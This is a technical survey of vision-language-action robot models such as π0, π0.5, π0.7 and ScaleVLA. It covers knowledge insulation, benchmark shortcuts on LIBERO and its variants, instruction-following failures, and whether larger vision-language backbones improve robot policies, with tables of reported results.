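| Knowledge insulation | Action expert | Errors in FAST tokens and web answers |
| π0.5 | Action expert, added late | Errors in FAST tokens and web answers, then the expert's gradients as well |

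π0.5 came shortly before knowledge insulation and protects the backbone less strictly. Black and colleagues first trained it for 280,000 steps with every movement written as FAST tokens. They then added an action expert and trained the whole model for another 80,000 steps, with web data in both stages. By the time the untrained expert arrived, the backbone had already learned to predict movements.

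### How much knowledge do the models lose?

In their main experiments, Driess and colleagues measure forgetting indirectly, by how often a robot follows instructions. A direct test would ask the backbone the same questions about pictures before and after robot training. In one example, they told a robot to clear a spoon into a bin. The robot running π0 ignored the instruction and grabbed a piece of trash. With π0-FAST, it succeeded but slowly. With knowledge insulation, it picked up the spoon and finished quickly.

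Driess and colleagues also compared the models on clearing a whole table. π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance. π0-FAST learned as quickly as the insulated model and followed instructions well, but took twice as long to clear the table. Predicting both tokens and continuous movements adds about 20% to the computation needed for training, but the faster learning more than makes up for this.

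These comparisons change several things at once, so the researchers also trained a model that differed from the insulated one only in letting the expert's gradients reach the backbone. The insulated model did better, but the evidence is only moderately strong. Physical Intelligence reports p-values of 0.083 for folding shirts and 0.049 for putting items in a drawer in an unfamiliar room. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

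Blocking gradients also matters less when the training includes web data. With web data, the model followed instructions well with or without blocking. Removing the web data hurt instruction-following more in the model without blocking than in the model with it. Blocking gradients and including web data seem to protect against much the same problem.

Standard benchmarks show smaller differences. On DROID, a set of tabletop tasks with a real robot arm, the insulated model scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and π0-FAST 0.45, each ±0.09. On LIBERO's long tasks, the insulated model and π0 scored nearly the same, at 85.8% and 85.2%. LIBERO may be a poor test for lost web knowledge, since models usually train on demonstrations of the tasks they are tested on.

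### π0.5 with and without web data

π0.5 provides the clearest figures on what continued training with web data adds. The researchers removed one source of data at a time, retrained the model, and asked a robot to move particular objects in a kitchen it had not seen. They recorded how often it went for the right object and how often it put that object in the right place. Some objects belonged to categories in the robot data and others did not. The table gives percentages from Physical Intelligence's announcement.

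| Training data | Familiar categories: right object | Familiar categories: success | Unfamiliar categories: right object | Unfamiliar categories: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86 | 83 | 94 | 94 |
| No web data | 86 | 82 | 80 | 74 |
| No laboratory data from other robots | 74 | 67 | 67 | 49 |
| No data from stationary robots in homes | 66 | 57 | 33 | 31 |

Removing web data cut success with unfamiliar categories from 94% to 74% but made almost no difference with familiar ones. Most of that loss came from the robot choosing the wrong object, since the share of attempts in which it went for the right one fell by 14 percentage points.

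The full model did better with unfamiliar categories than with familiar ones, which suggests that the unfamiliar trials were easier in some other way. The fair comparison is therefore between rows in the same column. Even the model in the "no web data" row started from a backbone pretrained on web data, so the 20-point drop measures only the effect of continuing to train on web data. The effect of web pretraining as a whole could be much larger.

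Removing data from other robots reduced performance more in every column of the results. Without the recordings from stationary robots in homes, the robot went for the right unfamiliar object only a third of the time. Web data may supply an object's name and appearance, but the model apparently needs varied robot data to connect them to a movement.

Black and colleagues also tested whole household tasks, such as making a bed and putting dishes in the sink, in rooms that were not in the training data. Removing web data from training made no statistically significant difference to performance. With 10 trials per task, a small effect could have gone unnoticed, but removing data from other robots clearly lowered performance in the same tests.

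Web data was more useful for deciding what to do next. Given an instruction such as "clean the bedroom", π0.5 first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the pillow", and then produces a chunk of movement to carry it out. In the researchers' notation,

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) × π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ),

where o is what the robot senses, ℓ is the overall instruction, ℓ̂ is the subtask and a is the chunk. The movement depends on the instruction only through the subtask. When the researchers removed web data from the part of the system that chooses subtasks and left the rest alone, performance fell significantly.

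However, general knowledge was not enough to choose good subtasks. GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, chose from a list of common subtasks without any training on robot data, and did worse than every other method the researchers tried. π0.5 did slightly better when it chose its own subtasks than when a human expert chose them, possibly because it had learned which subtasks its own movements could complete and when to move on to the next.

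Much of the benefit remained when π0.5 was trained to predict subtasks but did not generate them at run time. This version was second only to the full model. Subtask training therefore seems to improve the backbone's features as well as give the robot a plan to follow.

### Separate models for reasoning and movement

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models divide the work between two networks. The second generation, from July 2026, includes a VLA that can control an entire humanoid robot and Gemini Robotics ER 2, a vision-language model that, according to Google DeepMind (2026), plans tasks lasting several minutes. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), states that ER 2 is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash and outputs text. According to Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, it can use Google Search and leave the movement to any VLA.

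Training the VLA on robot data cannot erase anything from ER 2, because the two models do not share parameters. However, the planner's knowledge reaches the arm only through the instructions it passes on, a drawback SayCan also had in 2022. If ER 2 identifies a mug as fragile and instructs the VLA to grip it gently, the VLA still has to translate "gently" into commands for its gripper. The VLA therefore needs a backbone with some knowledge of its own. In the smallest version, which runs on the robot itself, that knowledge comes from Gemma, Google's family of small open models, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026). Google DeepMind followed with Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable VLA, with improvements in dexterity, reliability and safety.

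Physical Intelligence kept knowledge insulation in π0.7, which has a 4-billion-parameter backbone and an 860-million-parameter action expert. Ai and colleagues tested it on sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, and it followed the instructions much better than π0.5 did. π0.7 also has more varied data and more detailed prompts, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of insulation.

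π0.7 can also receive web knowledge as pictures. A separate image-generation model, which first learned from web images and videos, draws what the scene should look like a few seconds later, and the VLA works out how to get there. An instruction to open the fridge doesn't specify how to hold the handle, but a picture of the gripper around it does. The picture still has to show a grip that works, and the movement still has to come from the VLA.

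Insulation may not be essential. In *CogACT2*, Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026) attached an action network to a small vision-language model and let the action network's gradients flow freely into the backbone. The combined model, which has only 2.4 billion parameters, succeeded in 94.6% of attempts on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark. It succeeded in 74.0% on another, RoboTwin 2.0, where it trained in tidy scenes and was tested in randomized ones. CogACT2 learned from about 9,800 hours of robot recordings, along with other data, and enough varied data may limit the damage to the backbone's web knowledge. The results show that the backbone kept or relearned enough of that knowledge for these tasks, but not that it kept all of it.

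### Why the action expert may not use what the backbone knows

When a robot ignores an instruction, its backbone may no longer encode what the words mean, or it may still encode their meaning while the action expert does not use it. The instruction-following experiments cannot fully separate these explanations.

The second can arise because the action expert learns only to reproduce demonstrations. Suppose that in every recording from a certain kitchen, the operator starts by picking up the plate, and the instruction always says to do so. The image alone is then enough to predict the movement. In general, if the instruction ℓ adds no information about the demonstrated action A once the image o is known, the best prediction from o and ℓ is the same as from o alone, so training does not require the expert to use the instruction. If someone later asks for the spoon, the robot may still reach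 for the plate, even if the backbone could point out the spoon when asked.

Blocking gradients doesn't solve this, because the cause is in the demonstrations. Driess and colleagues acknowledge that their model's ability to follow instructions is "still far from perfect", probably because such correlations remain in the data.

Web data helps the expert only indirectly, because a captioned photograph has no robot movement attached and so trains only the backbone. The expert learns to interpret the backbone's features only from robot data. Its success with an unfamiliar object therefore depends on whether the backbone produces features similar enough to those from the demonstrations. π0.5's results with unfamiliar categories show that this can work well for picking up household objects, but the training doesn't guarantee it.

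Liang and colleagues address the problem in two ways. One is ImageAct, which creates extra training data by using the geometry of the scene in a still image to calculate where a gripper should move for a given instruction. The same image can yield different movements for different instructions, so the network cannot predict the right movement from the image alone. The calculated movements contain no information about contact or force, and Liang and colleagues use them only to supplement real demonstrations.

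They also strengthen the effect of language while the robot is working, with a technique called classifier-free guidance. During training, they sometimes leave out the instruction, so the network learns to predict movements both with and without it. The robot's software can then compare the two predictions and exaggerate the difference. A common form is

v_guided = v_with + β(v_with − v_without),

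where β sets the strength. If the velocity is 1.0 with the instruction and 0.8 without it, a β of 1.7 raises it to 1.34.

Liang and colleagues found that success consistently improved when they sometimes left out instructions during training and afterwards used guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the action network's predictions with and without the instruction. If the network had ignored language completely, there would have been no difference to exaggerate. The instruction was probably reaching the network but influencing the movement too little.

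## Do robot models understand instructions or repeat familiar scenes?

If each training scene comes with only one task, a policy can learn to ignore its instructions and still complete almost every task in a benchmark that pairs the same scenes with the same instructions. The score therefore doesn't show whether the instructions affected the robot's movements.

### How LIBERO is built

LIBERO, the simulated benchmark on which π0 averaged 94.2%, has this weakness. It contains 130 tasks, according to RoboVerse, a simulation platform that includes it, but VLA studies usually report results for 40, in four suites of ten. Instructions in the Spatial suite identify objects by position, as in "the black bowl next to the cookie box". In the Object suite, the robot handles different groceries. The Goal suite has different tasks in one scene, and each task in the Long suite combines several steps.

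The test uses the same tasks as training. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the instruction, objects, background and criterion for success are unchanged, and that only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. A score near 100% shows that a policy can reliably repeat its training tasks, but not that it could do anything else.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, state the problem as an inequality:

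I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left side measures how much information the instruction ℓ and the action a share once the image v is known, and the right side measures how uncertain the instruction is given the image. If each scene has one task, the right side is zero, so the instruction cannot help a policy predict the action. If a scene has ten equally likely tasks, the right side is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a policy that cannot read the instruction should succeed about 10% of the time.

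Two experiments support this. Lian and colleagues trained one model with instructions and another without them. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models that were already trained and removed the instructions only during the test. One of the models they tested was OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs chunks of continuous movement. The table gives success rates in percent.

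| Model | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues, trained with instructions | 97.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 97.4 |
| Lian and colleagues, trained without instructions | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, with instructions | 97.6 | 98.4 | 94.5 | 97.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, instructions removed | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5, with instructions | 98.8 | 98.2 | 92.4 | 98.0 |
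| π0.5, instructions removed | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 |

Without instructions, all three models scored almost exactly at chance in the Goal suite but often succeeded in the other suites. π0's average fell further, from 94.2% to 18.5%. This drop is harder to interpret because π0 may depend more on the words, or an empty instruction may be so unlike its training data that it disrupts the movement.

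### Changing one thing at a time

Two extensions of LIBERO from October 2025 test policies under conditions that differ from those in training. One of them, LIBERO-PRO, changes the appearance or size of objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues used it to test OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 attempts per task.

Changes in position hurt performance most visibly. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the object had moved more than 0.2 of the simulator's units, and that of π0.5 fell to zero at about 0.4. The arm kept reaching for the old location. When Zhou and colleagues removed the bottle of salad dressing the robot was told to pick up, the gripper closed on empty air. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot picked up the salad dressing as usual. These are individual examples without success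 rates, but Yu and colleagues found in November 2026 that success on LIBERO-PRO still dropped sharply with every backbone they tried, though the drop was smallest with the largest backbone.

LIBERO-Plus, by Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), has about 10,000 test tasks and seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in percent from their initial study of single changes.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
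|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 |

Some of the camera changes were large, although Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. They moved the camera up to twice as far away, or by 15 to 75 degrees around the scene. A new viewpoint changes how distances in the image correspond to movements of the arm. Web knowledge about bowls doesn't help with this, so the drops for camera and starting pose are weak evidence of whether the model understood the task.

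Rewording the instruction lowered success by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven changes tested. This could mean that the models understand language well, or that they hardly use it. To find out which, Fei and colleagues kept the scene the same and changed the target object in the instruction, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually went for the original object.

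Scores on LIBERO-Plus have since risen a lot. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a model that predicts changes in the scene as well as actions, and reports scores of 87.8% overall and 91.2% with reworded instructions. CogACT2 reached 94.6% overall. But rewording an instruction doesn't change the task, so a policy that ignores the words can pass this part of the test.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under 22 kinds of disturbance, including blurred images, delayed commands and misleading instructions. The models succeeded 79% to 97% of the time without disturbances and 40% to 63% with them. When the instruction included competing content, OpenVLA-OFT lost nearly all of its success, while five of the other models kept at least 60% of theirs. This suggests that OpenVLA-OFT doesn't simply ignore language, because extra words would not affect a policy that did. The words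 can apparently disrupt its movements even when they fail to select the right task.

### Asking for the plate

Suppose a policy has learned from 50 demonstrations in one kitchen scene, all with the instruction "pick up the bowl". A plate stood beside the bowl every time, but nobody touched it. If someone now asks for the plate, any ability to distinguish "plate" from "bowl" must come from earlier training, because the instruction never changed in the demonstrations.

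| What the robot does | What this suggests | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up the bowl | The familiar scene outweighs the words | Remove the bowl |
| Reaches for the plate but cannot lift it | It found the right object but lacks a suitable grasp | Demonstrate the grasp on other plates |
| Picks up the plate | The words selected the object, and the robot could grasp it | Swap the objects' positions and ask for each in turn |
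| Stops or moves aimlessly | Very little, since the new words may have disrupted control | Reword the familiar instruction |

Removing the bowl distinguishes between two explanations for the first outcome. If the gripper closes where the bowl used to be, the policy has memorized a location. If the robot now picks up the plate, it could already connect the word with the object, but the bowl influenced its movements more.

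Fang, Feng and colleagues ran tests of this kind with LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 tasks that mostly give new instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes. They recorded how often the gripper touched the requested object, and how often the robot completed the new task or completed the old one instead. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Touched the right object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
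|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

All three models score above 94% on ordinary LIBERO. In one group of tasks, the researchers removed the object that the robot had learned to pick up. Average success rose from 20% to 40%, and π0.5 improved from 24.4% to 54.4%. The models could therefore carry out some of the new instructions, but only when the familiar object was out of view.

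### Finding the object and finishing the task

π0 seemed to understand instructions better in the earlier simulated study by Fang, Zhang and colleagues. Their fine-tuned version came close to the right object in 84.5% of attempts, while in LIBERO-CF π0 touched the right object in 28.8%. LIBERO-CF is the stricter test because the gripper has to make contact and a familiar alternative is usually in view.

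Changing the wording of an instruction made π0 less likely to approach the right object and less likely to complete the task. When the instruction included a phrase telling the robot not to touch an irrelevant object, the rate of approaching the right object fell from 95.9% to 71.9%, and the success rate fell from 46.5% to 22.2%. When the instruction described an object by its appearance, such as "a purple object" for an eggplant, the approach rate fell only slightly, from 99.0% to 95.5%, but the success rate fell from 59.8% to 43.1%.

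The second result is odd because the grasp that works on an eggplant doesn't depend on what it is called. Similarly, when only the destination changed, the robot's success at grasping varied by up to 40%, even though it had to pick up the same object in the same way. These models don't cleanly separate understanding the task from carrying out the movement, so unfamiliar words or objects can spoil a grasp that the robot has practiced.

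Combining unusual wording with a distracting object caused a different failure. The models usually found a carrot when the instruction called it a rabbit's favorite vegetable. When a toy rabbit was also on the table, they went for the wrong object much more often, especially the fine-tuned π0. Fang, Zhang and colleagues also asked PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0 starts from, about these instructions and objects. It understood them fairly well before robot training, so the failures don't seem to come from missing web knowledge.

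### Shortcuts in larger datasets

Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found it in policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million robot recordings from many separate projects. In simulation, they told three of these policies to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead tried to pick up a Coke can, a task that appears only in the part of the collection recorded for RT-1.

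The collection is large, but each project typically recorded a few tasks in a few places from a few camera angles. The look of a scene therefore reveals which project it came from, and the project reveals the likely task. For two sub-datasets with no overlap, Xing and colleagues calculate the strength of the link between an irrelevant factor, such as the viewpoint, and a relevant one, such as the object's position, as

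4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of both factors within both sub-datasets, in bits. With one viewpoint and one position in each, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the viewpoint gives away the position completely. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common positions in each, every factor contributes 2 bits, C is 8, and the link falls to a third.

Researchers tested on a real arm whether π0 follows instructions or repeats the task it has seen from a familiar viewpoint. They fine-tuned it on one instruction filmed from one viewpoint and a second instruction filmed from another. When they gave the second instruction from the first viewpoint, the robot tended to carry out the first instruction, and it succeeded in 20% of these tests. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, so that the viewpoint no longer determined the task. Success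 rose to 75%, and the robot stopped doing the wrong task. When they used software to generate the missing views instead of adding new demonstrations, success rose to 55%.

Lian and colleagues looked for the same problem in two broad datasets, BridgeData V2 and the RT-1 recordings. A model trained without instructions reached a loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for one trained with them, so images alone predict much of the movement. In simulated scenes that neither model had trained on, the model without instructions succeeded almost 0% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the model with them. They present the near-zero result as evidence of a shortcut, but it also suggests that the model trained with instructions used them to some extent.

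### What makes robots follow instructions better

The most direct remedy is to demonstrate several tasks in the same scene. Fang, Feng and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 real-robot demonstrations of a main task and varied the number of demonstrations for four alternative instructions. With no demonstrations of the alternatives, the robot completed them in 3 of 40 attempts. This rose to 8 with one demonstration of each and to 22 with two.

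Training on more varied data helps less with new wording than with new camera positions. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional recordings with altered scenes and wording. Success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, mostly because the model coped better with new camera positions, where success rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. With reworded instructions, it rose from 81.0% to 85.8%. When Fang, Zhang and colleagues trained π0 on paraphrases, unfamiliar verbs no longer stopped it from finding the right object, but they still lowered task success from 56.6% to 45.1%.

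Guidance exaggerates the instruction's effect on the predicted movement and requires no extra demonstrations. To measure that effect, Fang, Feng and colleagues trained a second model without instructions for comparison. On LIBERO-CF, guidance raised π0.5's success rate from 13.2% to 21.7% and reduced the share of attempts in which it completed the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%. They also tried leaving out some instructions during training, as the CogACT2 team did, but this made π0.5 much worse. CogACT2's training data included different movements for the same image, which may have kept its network from learning to ignore the instructions.

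Lian and colleagues changed the training objective instead. They rewarded the model for

log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v),

which is high when the action makes the instruction easier to guess than the image alone does. Success in the unfamiliar simulated scenes rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. The four test tasks used different objects, however, so this is weaker evidence about instruction-following than a test with several tasks in one scene.

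Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, removed the images from part of the training. They first showed that a small VLA could rely too heavily on images. When told to move in a particular direction, such as up or down, it moved the right way in 98% of cases with the matching image. This fell to 63% without an image and to 35%, worse than chance, with an image from a movement in the opposite direction.

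To teach a policy the link between words and movement directly, Lin and colleagues split 9,560 demonstrations into short segments, such as lifting or pressing. A vision-language model proposed the segments and their descriptions, and people checked them, leaving about 33,000. The policy then learned to predict each movement from its description and the robot's joint and gripper state, without images. Finally, the team fine-tuned it with images as usual.

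They tested the result on a real robot arm that had to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three shelf positions or place a drink in one of nine cells. The starting scene was the same for every target within a task, so only the instruction identified the target. Each version made 60 attempts.

| Training before fine-tuning | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 38.3% |
| The same segments with images | 48.3% |
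| Segments without images | 81.7% |
| Both kinds mixed | 83.3% |

The second and third rows use the same movements and descriptions, so the difference must come from removing the images. On LIBERO, where a policy can often succeed without reading the instruction, the corresponding scores were 94.4% and 95.3%. The method teaches the robot what "left" and "lift" mean for its arm, but not how to recognize a plate, which still depends on the backbone and on training with images.

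Reasoning before acting has less direct support. In published results collected by Yu and colleagues, CoT-VLA, which generates an intermediate image before it moves, scores 87.6% on LIBERO's Goal suite, compared with 79.2% for OpenVLA. The Goal suite does require models to use the instructions, but the two models also differ in other ways, so the intermediate image may not explain the gap. *Act with Intent* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2026) takes a related approach without a written plan. A separate vision-language model interprets the purpose of each demonstrated segment, and the action network learns to infer that purpose from the robot's ordinary inputs.

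### Is narrow fine-tuning to blame?

One objection is that these results reflect fine-tuning on small datasets, not VLAs in general. π0.5, for example, had much broader training before it learned LIBERO's 40 tasks, and it succeeded 94% of the time with unfamiliar object categories in a new kitchen.

The real-robot tests by Fang, Feng and colleagues partly support this reply. They fine-tuned π0.5 to pick up a cup, then asked it to pick up a cube or a basketball, neither of which appeared in the fine-tuning data. The model succeeded in five of ten attempts with the cube and six of ten with the basketball, so it had kept some abilities from its earlier training. In four of the five failures with the cube, the cup task interfered.

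But broad training doesn't reliably prevent the problem. The policies that reached for a Coke can had trained on one of the largest public collections of robot data. Fang, Zhang and colleagues trained a version of π0 that started from the vision-language model and learned movement only from BridgeData V2. It completed 48.9% of their tasks, while the version that had first gone through Physical Intelligence's much broader robot training completed 30.4%.

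The 94% result also leaves the question open, because the robot has no memorized task to repeat in an unfamiliar kitchen. A harder test would be to give it a new instruction in a kitchen where it has done one job hundreds of times.

A robot model's ability to follow instructions seems to depend on whether its training data breaks the link between scene and task. Xing and colleagues note that the π0.5 and Gemini Robotics teams largely avoided Open X-Embodiment and collected data in which they held some factors fixed and deliberately varied others. Variety can even do harm if it is badly arranged. In one simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, and the policy's success with new combinations of viewpoint and task fell to zero.

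## Does a more capable backbone make a better robot policy?

A policy follows instructions better when it is trained on more varied demonstrations, but people have to record them. A better pretrained backbone might bring some of the same benefit without the extra recording. Researchers can test this by changing only the backbone and keeping the demonstrations and the action network the same. If web knowledge helps a robot move, the robot should succeed more often as the backbone becomes more capable.

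### One action network, six backbones

Yu and colleagues tested this in November 2026 by attaching the same action network to six vision-language models: Qwen3-VL with 2 and 32 billion parameters, Cosmos-Reason2 with 2, 8 and 32 billion, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with 552 billion. ScaleVLA is the version with the DeepSeek model. They froze the backbones and trained only the action network, which started from random parameters and learned every movement from the demonstrations.

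The figure of 552 billion overstates the computation used for each movement, because the DeepSeek model is a mixture of experts and uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. ScaleVLA also skips the half of the language network that would write text. In simulated kitchen tasks, it took 216 milliseconds to produce an action chunk on four graphics processors, while the smallest Cosmos-Reason2 took 115 milliseconds on one.

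The benefit was largest when demonstrations were scarce. The table gives success rates in percent on two LIBERO suites, Goal and Long. The three smaller backbones are all versions of Cosmos-Reason2.

| Suite and demonstrations per task | 2B | 8B | 32B | 552B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 5 | 39.4 | 60.6 | 61.2 | 77.4 |
| Goal, 10 | 55.0 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| Goal, 25 | 85.2 | 83.0 | 90.4 | 97.6 |
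| Goal, 50 | 85.6 | 88.6 | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| Long, 5 | 24.0 | 40.0 | 37.6 | 62.2 |
| Long, 10 | 56.0 | 65.2 | 66.4 | 75.0 |
| Long, 25 | 69.6 | 65.6 | 83.6 | 84.6 |
| Long, 50 | 82.4 | 87.2 | 83.8 | 86.8 |

On Goal, the largest model did slightly better with 10 demonstrations per task than the smallest did with 50. As the number of demonstrations rose from 5 to 50, the largest model's lead over the smallest shrank from 38 percentage points to 10 on Goal, and from 38 to 4 on Long.

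Success with few demonstrations also tended to rise with model size within the Cosmos-Reason2 family. With 10 demonstrations on Goal, the three models succeeded 55%, 70% and 83% of the time, from smallest to largest. This is the study's best evidence for an effect of size, because these models have more in common with each other than with the DeepSeek model.

### Fewer demonstrations or faster training?

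All the policies in the table trained for 5,000 steps, which was too few for the smallest model. Yu and colleagues also trained the smallest and largest models for longer, still with five demonstrations per task.

| Suite and backbone | 5,000 steps | 20,000 steps | 40,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 2B | 39.4 | 67.4 | 69.6 |
| Goal, 552B | 77.4 | 77.2 | Not reported |
| Long, 2B | 24.0 | 50.6 | 55.2 |
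| Long, 552B | 62.2 | 71.8 | Not reported |

After 20,000 steps, the gap on Goal was 10 points instead of 38, and the gap on Long was 21. About three quarters of the original gap on Goal and nearly half of the gap on Long therefore came from the small model learning more slowly. In practice, learning speed matters less than the number of demonstrations, because computer time is usually easier to get than an operator's time. The comparison between 10 and 50 demonstrations also used 5,000 steps, so the fivefold saving in demonstrations might shrink if both models trained for longer.

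### A gap that grew with more data

The pattern was different on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, where ScaleVLA's lead over the best smaller backbone grew with more training data. Yu and colleagues trained policies on 30 or 100 computer-generated demonstrations per task and tested them in kitchens unlike those in training. With 30 demonstrations, ScaleVLA succeeded 30.7% of the time and the best smaller backbone 25.6%, a gap of about 5 points. With 100, the success rates were 54.9% and 45.6%, a gap of about 9 points.

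This doesn't necessarily conflict with the LIBERO results. LIBERO tests policies on their training tasks, and once scores approach 100% a better model has little room to pull ahead, while RoboCasa leaves plenty. ScaleVLA's relative lead stayed the same, at about 1.2 times the success rate of the best smaller model in both cases. At the least, more than tripling the demonstrations did not make up for a weaker backbone.

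Among the smaller models, size made little difference on RoboCasa. With 100 demonstrations, Qwen3-VL scored 45.2% at 2 billion parameters and 43.3% at 32 billion. ScaleVLA's lead was also small on DexJoCo, a set of simulated tasks for two dexterous hands. When the simulator randomized the whole scene, ScaleVLA averaged 24.4%, compared with 22.1% for the best smaller model. With 750 attempts per model, chance could easily explain that difference.

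### Was size responsible?

ScaleVLA's largest gain in average success came on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects or surroundings in LIBERO's tasks. Yu and colleagues tested their policies there without retraining them. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Backbone | Average | Object, new surroundings | Goal, changed objects | Goal, new surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2B | 29.3 | 25.2 | 38.4 | 24.2 |
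| Qwen3-VL, 32B | 22.8 | 12.6 | 44.2 | 11.6 |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 2B | 23.3 | 11.8 | 37.6 | 20.6 |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 8B | 31.3 | 23.6 | 37.6 | 32.6 |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 32B | 30.1 | 32.4 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| ScaleVLA, 552B | 45.1 | 31.2 | 56.4 | 47.8 |

Policy performance does not rise steadily with backbone size up to 32 billion parameters. Larger versions of Qwen3-VL did worse, while Cosmos-Reason2 improved from 2 to 8 billion parameters and then leveled off. The 14-point gain appears only with the DeepSeek model, which is 17 times larger than the next largest. There may be a threshold between 32 and 552 billion parameters, but one model above it is not enough to establish that size caused the gain.

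The DeepSeek model also has a different architecture, comes from a different developer and presumably learned from different data. On RoboCasa, it turned each observation into about 568 tokens, compared with 212 for the other models. If the extra tokens mostly describe the images, the action network received more detailed information about where objects were. Yu and colleagues report no test with equal numbers of tokens.

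Success also depends on which of the backbone's layers the action network reads features from. *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) found that, on another robot model, changing only this layer could raise the success rate from 51.1% to 60.9%. Yu and colleagues took features from the smaller backbones at matching relative depths and from the DeepSeek model at the boundary between its two halves. They also trained each policy only once, so the results don't show how much success varies between training runs. A smaller DeepSeek model with the same number of image tokens would make a much better comparison than Qwen3-VL or Cosmos-Reason2.

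### Plugging in a charger

Yu and colleagues also tested three backbones on a real two-armed robot. The right arm had to pick up a phone charger and hand it to the left arm, which had to align the plug with a socket in a power strip, push it in and let go. The policies trained on 171 demonstrations of the whole task and 132 shorter recordings of the insertion.

One of the smaller backbones came from π0.5 and had already been trained on a large amount of robot data. The researchers gave it the same new action network as the others. In the altered layouts, they moved or rotated the charger, or moved the power strip.

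| Backbone | Familiar layout | Altered layouts | Median insertion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2, 2B | 4 of 10 | 5 of 15 | 85.9 s |
| π0.5's backbone | 8 of 10 | 7 of 15 | 81.2 s |
| ScaleVLA, 552B | 9 of 10 | 8 of 15 | 58.1 s |

All three policies took about the same time to grasp the charger and hand it over. In the familiar layout, every failure happened during insertion, and ScaleVLA was also faster at this stage (the table gives times for successful attempts only). If a larger backbone helped only with understanding instructions, it should have made no difference here, because the task never changed.

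Ten attempts are too few to be sure of the gain. If the smallest and largest backbones were equally good, a difference as large as 9 of 10 against 4 of 10 would occur about 6% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. With the altered layouts included, the counts are 17 of 25 against 9 of 25, and a difference that large would occur about 5% of the time. ScaleVLA's lead over π0.5's backbone, 17 against 15, is not evidence of a difference. A small backbone with robot training may therefore do about as well as a very large one without it, although ScaleVLA's faster insertions suggest some remaining advantage.

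The smallest and largest models predicted the demonstrators' actions almost equally well in recordings held back from training, with average errors of 0.0095 and 0.0094. These averages include long stretches of easy movement, so they could hide a difference in the last few millimeters before the plug goes in. The recordings also don't show how a policy recovers after it puts the plug in the wrong place.

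### Studies that found little benefit

Before ScaleVLA, *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned nine vision-language models into robot policies using the same small action network. It trained all the weights, including the backbone's, and used three simulated benchmarks: CALVIN, in which a robot attempts up to five tasks in a row; SimplerEnv, which tests policies trained on real recordings in simulated copies of the scenes; and LIBERO's Long suite. The table shows five of the nine models.

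| Backbone | CALVIN, tasks completed out of 5 | SimplerEnv | LIBERO Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2, 1.7B | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, 2B | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, 4B | 3.94 | 56.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, 30B | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

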